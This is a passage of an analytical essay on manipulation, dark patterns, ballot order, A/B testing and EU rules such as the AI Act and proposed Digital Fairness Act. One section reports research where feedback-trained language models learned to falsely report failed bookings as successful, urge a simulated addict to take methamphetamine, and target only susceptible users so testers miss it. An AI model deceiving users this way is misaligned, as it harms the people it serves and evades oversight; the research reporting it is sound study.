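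Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so a default stops being manipulative once somebody properly announces it, even if it steers just as many people as before. One can accept this and still value openness for its own sake, but if the default works equally well when announced, its effect can't come from being hidden.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If bypassing reason means that the person doesn't reason at all, the definition excludes peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips. If it means any influence other than rational argument, the definition includes dressing up for a job interview. One could count suitable emotions as part of reason, but then one has to say which emotional appeals are suitable, which is more or less the original question of what makes an influence manipulative.

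Manipulation may have no exact definition. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest that the concept may have clear central cases and blurred edges, like the concept of a mountain. Geologists study mountains without agreeing on the smallest one. Sunstein considers a warning about deer on the road clearly not manipulative and subliminal advertising clearly manipulative, although this standard example of manipulation hardly works.

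### Where deliberation goes wrong

Asking what happens to deliberation when an influence works is more useful than asking whether the influence bypasses it. Most cases fall into three kinds, and each needs a different remedy.

| What happens | Cases | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is settled before deliberation starts | Forgotten subscriptions; accidental Prime memberships; organ donors who never heard of the rule; emails that people open out of habit | A prompt to decide |
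| Deliberation lacks time or attention | The car buyer and the false policeman; distracted readers of the robbery reports; people worn down by an aggressive sign-up screen | A delay, or an easier way to refuse |
| Deliberation runs on misleading material | Invented "was" prices; ticket prices without the fee; hidden rewards; chatbots with a hidden goal | The missing or correct information |

The first kind comes closest to the bypass argument, and the cancellations that followed when payment cards were replaced are strong evidence that it exists. But these choices are settled early simply because doing nothing has consequences and nobody has asked the person to decide. Subliminal messages and priming would be purer examples of bypassing deliberation, since they are supposed to change a choice the person is actually making, but the evidence for them is the weakest.

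The second kind is probably less common than advice about scams suggests. Distraction seems to make people worse at using the labels "true" and "false", and frightened people obey. But a time limit didn't significantly increase anchoring, and urgent messages worked poorly in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment and at the San Diego hospital. Hurry seems to matter most when a few seconds of checking would have exposed the trick.

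More thinking is not enough to counter the third kind of influence. A visitor to StubHub could have compared list prices all afternoon and still chosen too expensive a seat, because those prices left out the fee. The visitor has to be told the fee or know that it is missing. The bypass argument is most misleading here because it suggests a pause before paying, which would do little for people who have already compared the wrong prices carefully.

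Several cases don't fit neatly into one kind. StubHub's late disclosure of its fee belongs to two, because it misleads people while they choose and then makes it harder to reconsider. Where frames belong depends on why they work, which is disputed. If people take the wording as a hint, frames that give a misleading hint belong to the third kind. If the wording instead shifts the point from which people measure gains and losses, the information is true and the fault lies in how people weigh it.

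It is harder to say whether deliberation is bypassed when a subscriber always means to cancel next month. The subscriber knows about the fee, has plenty of time and thinks about cancelling every month. Their only false belief is that they will cancel later, and nobody else gave them that belief.

Of these influences, anchoring is the hardest to describe as bypassing deliberation. People who had watched the wheel of fortune spin could deliberate about their answers, yet the number it landed on still shifted their estimates. Without an agreed explanation of anchoring, it is hard to say whether it interferes with deliberation or is part of how people deliberate about numbers they don't know.

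## Accident, selection and design

A ballot paper, a cancellation page and a chatbot can all lead people into predictable mistakes, but the misleading cue may be there by accident, by selection (it was kept because it got results) or by design.

### First on the ballot

Every ballot has to list one candidate first. Since 1975, California officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet at random before each statewide election to order the candidates. They then rotate the names, so that the candidate at the top in one Assembly district moves to the bottom in the next. Any effect of the order is accidental, because nobody chooses who benefits.

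Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) used the lottery to study elections from 1978 to 2002 in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. In general elections, being listed first helped candidates from minor parties and candidates for non-partisan offices, but had no clear effect for the major parties. In primaries it helped all candidates, and it might have changed the winner in roughly 9 per cent of them. The difference is probably because voters can use party labels to choose between candidates in a general election, but all the candidates in a primary share the same label.

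In Texas primaries, each county draws lots to decide the order of candidates on the ballot. Darren Grant (2017) found that moving from last place to first added nearly ten percentage points to a candidate's vote share in obscure contests, such as those for judges. The effect was small in a few prominent races, where voters presumably knew whom they wanted.

A 1951 Florida law puts candidates from the governor's party first on every ballot. Democrats passed it when they dominated the state, and it now favours Republicans. A federal judge struck it down in 2019 after hearing evidence that being listed first added several percentage points to a candidate's vote, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2020, ruling that the dispute was not one for the courts.

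Suppose four candidates are running in each state, and being listed first on the ballot adds three points to a candidate's vote share. In California, each candidate gets the bonus in about a quarter of the districts, so nobody gains much of an advantage overall. In Florida, the same candidate gets it everywhere. Voters may be equally susceptible in both states, but only Florida's rule makes that susceptibility consistently benefit one side.

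### Practices that survive because they pay

The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999) that competition favors sales practices that exploit customers' biases. Firms that profit from these practices will do better than their rivals, whether or not anyone in the firm understands why the practices work. Natural selection similarly gave moths good camouflage without any moth understanding how birds see.

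StubHub's experiment gives a rough idea of the speed. Imagine ten ticket sites of equal size, one of which shows its fee late only because its programmer found that easier. Suppose that this raises its revenue per visitor by 21 per cent, as it did for StubHub, and that every site spends its revenue on attracting the next year's visitors. After *n* years the site's share of the market is

share = 1.21^*n* ÷ (1.21^*n* + 9)

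The firm's market share grows from 10 per cent to 52 per cent after 12 years and about 92 per cent after 24. If rivals notice its success and copy its checkout, late fees will spread much faster, and the rivals don't have to understand the fees either.

The calculation assumes that customers never catch on, but the newspaper readers who turned down an automatically renewing trial did. A practice that drives away enough people will die out by the same process. A practice may also have survived because customers like it, so its success alone doesn't show that it exploits them.

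Hanson and Kysar concluded that manufacturers should be liable for the harm their products cause, whatever they knew or intended. If competition can produce exploitation that nobody knew about or intended, a rule that requires knowledge or intent will often leave nobody liable.

### Five weeks of testing

A company can use experiments to find out which designs work without waiting for its competitors to fail. In an A/B test, it shows some visitors the existing version of a page and others a changed version, and keeps whichever does better. In the invented example below, a subscription service tests one change a week to its cancellation process, and keeps each change if fewer of the people who open their account page go on to cancel.

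| Change | Reason someone proposed it | Cancellation rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cancellation link to the help menu | The account page looks cluttered | 4.0% → 3.8% | Kept |
| Show the date of the next payment | Customers keep asking for it | 3.8% → 3.9% | Dropped |
| List the benefits members will lose | Few members know about them | 3.8% → 3.6% | Kept |
| Put "Keep my membership" in the brand colour | It matches the other pages | 3.6% → 3.3% | Kept |
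| Fit the whole process on one page | It needs less code | 3.3% → 3.7% | Dropped |

After five weeks, cancellations have fallen by about a sixth, and the cancellation process has begun to resemble the one Amazon called Iliad. Every proposal had an innocent reason, but the company judged the changes by the cancellation rate, which falls both when members decide to stay and when they can't find the link to cancel. If the company had also counted how many people tried to leave and failed, it would have kept different changes.

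Chance limits this kind of selection. The service would need about 150,000 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 4.0 to 3.8 per cent. A small firm running the same tests would choose its changes more or less at random, so its page would change in no consistent direction.

In *Digital Fairness Act*, a brief on the European Union's plans for consumer law, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) blame manipulative design mainly on business models. A service that earns money from people's time and attention has an incentive to keep them longer than they would like, and manipulative features are a predictable result. On this view, banning one feature does not remove the incentive that produced it.

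### A chatbot that learned whom to mislead

Selection can also shape what a chatbot says. Companies can train language models on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, so that replies people like become more common. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the possible effects of such training. They trained models in settings such as booking travel and talking through personal problems, where other language models played the users and rated the replies.

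The models reliably learned to manipulate users where it raised their ratings, although nobody had told them to. In the booking task, a model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In another conversation, a model encouraged a fictitious recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward manipulation, a model could also learn to pick them out and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A tester could easily miss this, because the chance that 50 randomly chosen conversations include no susceptible user is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Williams and colleagues tried using another model to filter out bad replies during training. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model manipulated users more subtly.

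The experiments show what training on ratings can produce if some people reward such replies. They don't measure how many real people would, because the researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond. They also differ from the experiments on chatbots with a hidden goal, in which someone had written the goal down.

### Counting dark patterns

It is hard to say how many misleading cues are deliberate, because an observer usually sees the page but not the reason for it. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues came unusually close to an estimate in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). They used software to examine about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns, on about 11 per cent of the sites. The software could detect only text-based patterns, so the true share was probably higher.

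When Mathur and colleagues examined how some of the messages worked, they found deception on 183 sites, including countdown clocks that restarted when they reached zero and false reports of recent purchases generated by a program. Such clocks are designed deliberately, but not always by the shops that use them. The study also identified 22 companies that supplied dark patterns to other sites. A shopkeeper who installs such a product may believe the purchases are real and keep it because sales go up, so one firm's design spreads by selection among its customers.

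Later counts are much higher. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement from the European consumers' organisation, cites a 2022 study for the European Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps. The difference between 11 and 97 per cent mostly reflects different samples and methods, so it is weak evidence of change between 2019 and 2022.

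The British government published *Online choice architecture mapping* in November 2026. *UK shopping study finds pressure cues vary across platforms and stages* (Salvador, 2026) reports that researchers made 630 simulated shopping journeys on seven platforms and found an average of 15.7 different features that can shape what people buy. Reviews, popularity claims and suggestions of similar products appeared almost everywhere, while pop-ups, game-like promotions and prices split into parts were common on some platforms and rare on others.

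This was not a count of dark patterns, because a genuine review, which helps shoppers, looks the same as an invented one. Some large platforms manage without pop-ups and split prices, so a shop can evidently do business without them.

### What the origin changes

Someone who sees a default or a high "was" price usually doesn't know how it got there, so its origin can't change its effect on them. The origin makes a difference only when people know or suspect it, as in the framing experiments where the speaker was a competitor. Across many people, however, accidental cues push in various directions and partly cancel out, while selection and design favour the strongest version of a cue and the interests of whoever controls it.

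Accidents don't stay neutral for long if the people who correct them have an interest in the result. Suppose a company's forms contain 100 accidental flaws, of which 50 cost the company money and 50 cost its customers money. The company finds most of the first kind through its accounts and fixes 40. Customers notice fewer of the second kind and complain about fewer still, so the company fixes only ten. Of the 50 flaws that remain, 40 favour the company at its customers' expense, although nobody designed any of them.

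How a flaw arose also affects how likely it is to be corrected. Reporting a flaw can be enough if it is accidental and earns nothing. A flaw that survived because it was profitable tends to come back in another form unless the company changes how it measures success. If people chose the cue for its effect, telling them about it may achieve nothing, because they already know. According to the FTC, Amazon's executives went back to a sign-up page that they knew was misleading.

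Blame seems to increase from accident to selection to design. But judging blame is not simple, because people who steer others often had to influence them somehow.

### A push on a crowded train

Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing is not manipulative because some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to give the risks of an operation in some form, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Whatever they do will point people in some direction, so on this view they may as well choose a good one.

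People will always be subject to some unintended influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this doesn't by itself justify influencing them on purpose. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. A rival for the same job is standing by the door. Jones takes advantage of the crowding to bump the rival out just as the doors close, so that the rival will be late. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival out on purpose.

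The story defeats the argument as it stands, but it doesn't show that steering is always wrong. Jones wanted to harm his rival, while the surgeon may want to help the patient. A supporter of nudges can accept the point about Jones and defend good nudges by their aims and results. That defence depends on whether the surgeon is right about what the patient needs, not on whether influence is unavoidable.

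Another difference is that Jones could have travelled without aiming at anyone, whereas a surgeon who knows how framing works can't choose a wording without knowing its effect. The surgeon can give both survival and death rates, but must still choose which to mention first. When some order is unavoidable, people can draw lots so that nobody decides whom it will favour, as California does for the order of candidates at every election.

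Customers' preferences are sometimes a better basis for an arrangement than chance. A cafeteria that gave cakes and fruit equal turns at eye level would be neutral, but most customers might prefer to have the fruit there, and the manager could find out by asking them. A seller who profits from the result has more reason to use a neutral arrangement, or one chosen by someone independent, because the seller's opinion of what customers want is hard to trust.

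### Manipulating without meaning to

Someone who keeps a misleading page without asking why it works differs greatly from Jones, who knew exactly what he was doing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person manipulates anyone.

Marcia Baron argues in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014) that a manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, but need only be reckless about the means. On this view, a manager who keeps the cancellation page after reading complaints from people who couldn't find the link is manipulative, even if the manager never wanted to confuse anyone. It is harder to call the manager manipulative before the first complaint, though a manager who avoids reading complaints is also reckless.

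Kate Manne, in an article from the same year, goes further and thinks that people can manipulate others unwittingly. She describes Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. Joan believes that she is only being generous, but the story suggests that she is trying to make them pay attention. The example fits an executive who sincerely believes that customers love a confusing page. It fits the five-week test less well, because Joan has a motive that she doesn't recognise, while the staff who suggested tidying the menu may have had no hidden motive.

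Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits A/B testing best. In *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022), he argues that manipulators want to affect what people do but don't care whether their influence helps those people see their reasons. A firm that keeps whatever lowers cancellations is indifferent in this way, because it treats a clear explanation and a hidden link as equally good if they lower cancellations by the same amount. But the account may be too broad. A baker who leaves the door open so that the smell of bread reaches the street isn't trying to help people see their reasons either, and few people would call that manipulation.

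Radim Belohrad, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, thinks manipulation depends on a hidden intention rather than a hidden influence. On this view, the executives who restored a misleading page were manipulative, but a firm that had no idea why its page worked was not, because it had no intention to hide. That may be a fair description of the firm's character, but the customer pays the same amount either way.

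If manipulation requires an intention and computer programs have none, then programs cannot manipulate anyone, though people can manipulate others by using them. This account fits a chatbot instructed to sell a bad product, because a person wrote the instructions. But it implies that there was no manipulator in Williams and colleagues' experiments, because the people who trained the model wanted high ratings and the model, on this view, had no intentions.

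One alternative is to judge a program by its behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll and three colleagues, proposes that a system is manipulative if it acts *as if* it were intentionally and covertly trying to change someone. Researchers can test for this without settling whether the program has a mind. For example, a model that misleads only the users who will reward it for doing so behaves much like a person who deliberately chooses whom to deceive.

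Baron's idea of recklessness helps decide who is responsible for the program, a question that calling it manipulative doesn't settle. The first time a company trains a model on ratings, it may not foresee what the model will learn. But a company that has read about such experiments and runs no checks has knowingly taken a risk.

### Intent and effect in European law

Proof of a firm's intent is usually in internal memos and test results that customers never see. European lawmakers have therefore relied increasingly on a practice's actual or likely effects.

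| Rule | Applies to | What it prohibits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of distorting behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair free and informed decisions | Applies since February 2024 |
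| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | All traders with an online interface | Interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour | Proposed in November 2026 |

The AI Act combines the two approaches. The word "purposefully" describes the technique, but an effect on behaviour is enough even if nobody intended it, and the provider doesn't have to intend the harm. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 also consider systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments. However, the Act requires significant harm, which excludes many cases. A chatbot that talks someone into an unwanted $15 subscription probably doesn't cause enough harm to meet that requirement.

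Article 25 of the Digital Services Act doesn't require intent, and the Act's preamble covers practices that distort decisions "either on purpose or in effect". The article's weakness is that it applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. As Albert and colleagues complain, it isn't clear which practices that leaves for Article 25 to cover.

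The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would be a single regulation replacing a 2005 consumer protection directive that each of the 27 member states had put into its own law. According to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), lawmakers conceived the directive before personalised offers, influencer marketing and digital subscriptions became common.

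The proposal is not yet law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published the day after the proposal, notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had yet to take positions. Both can change the text. Traders would have 12 months to comply once it is in force. The blog calls this short, given how many firms would have to redesign their websites.

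Article 10 closely follows the wording of the Digital Services Act but covers every trader with a website or app. Because it uses the word "likely", an authority could show that the subscription service's page was likely to mislead people, perhaps with an experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's. It would not have to prove that anyone at the service meant to trap members, or trace the members who gave up. The Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU.

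Even a legal test based on likely effects requires evidence, and the company that ran the A/B tests often holds the best of it. Albert and colleagues therefore want to reverse the burden of proof, so that traders must show that their designs do not exploit consumers. This would make it riskier for a company to avoid learning why a page works. It would also be expensive for a small shop that has never tested anything, which is a reason to reverse the burden only when there are already signs of an unfair practice.

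### Ten banned designs

Under the proposal, some designs would be illegal without any inquiry into their effects. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported two days before publication that there would be ten. They include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), as well as fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

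Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list. Many of these designs were arguably illegal already, but they spread anyway, and authorities had to prove each one unfair through a complex legal assessment. With a list, an authority only has to show that the design is present.

A list is also weak against selection. A company that tests hundreds of variations and keeps the profitable ones will eventually find one that isn't among the ten, perhaps without looking for a loophole. Under the proposal, though, the general ban in Article 10 would still apply, Article 29 would prohibit conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, and the Commission could add designs to the list without a new law.

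Legal scholars disagree about that last power. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think it is too narrow, because the Commission could update only the digital part of a longer list of unfair practices, and unfair selling also happens in shops and on doorsteps. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises the concern that it is too broad, because under the EU treaties only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a law, and a new outright ban might be one of them.

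German researchers commenting in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) see the proposal as an important update for changing markets, provided that authorities apply it consistently.

### An off switch for addictive features

The proposal is less strict about addictive features, such as endless scrolling, videos that start by themselves, and "streaks", which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. Under Article 17, companies would have to let adults switch off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use", as Stanciuc puts it. The phrase covers design and something close to Baron's recklessness, since a company that could have foreseen the effect couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't intend it.

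The features would stay on until the user turned them off. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, wants them off by default and objects to leaving the responsibility with users. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate on the proposal for the Greens, fears that people will have to accept or refuse a list of features whenever they visit a site, as with cookie banners. She also says technology companies had asked for an off switch.

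Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replies that many adults like some of these features. A streak can help someone exercise or learn a language, so she wants people to be able to choose, using a very visible switch. A separate proposal, the Kids Act, would ban such features for children.

Virkkunen is right that a streak can serve a person's own goals. But people who like streaks could turn them on themselves, so this is a reason to offer a switch, not a reason to have streaks on by default. Judging by the American company that automatically enrolled new employees in a pension plan, the default will matter more than the switch, and many people who would rather not have endless scrolling will keep it. The habit that the switch is meant to help them control may also be one reason they never use it.

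The Commission considered having the features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that it rejected the idea partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. In the Commission's public consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred requiring people to opt in. These respondents chose to take part and already wanted action, so they are not a fair sample of Europeans, but their answers do not support the default the Commission chose.

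She also warns that some addictive features might already be illegal under the general ban on manipulative design, and that a company could try to defend one by arguing that users were free to turn it off. She wants the text to make clear that this is not a valid defence.
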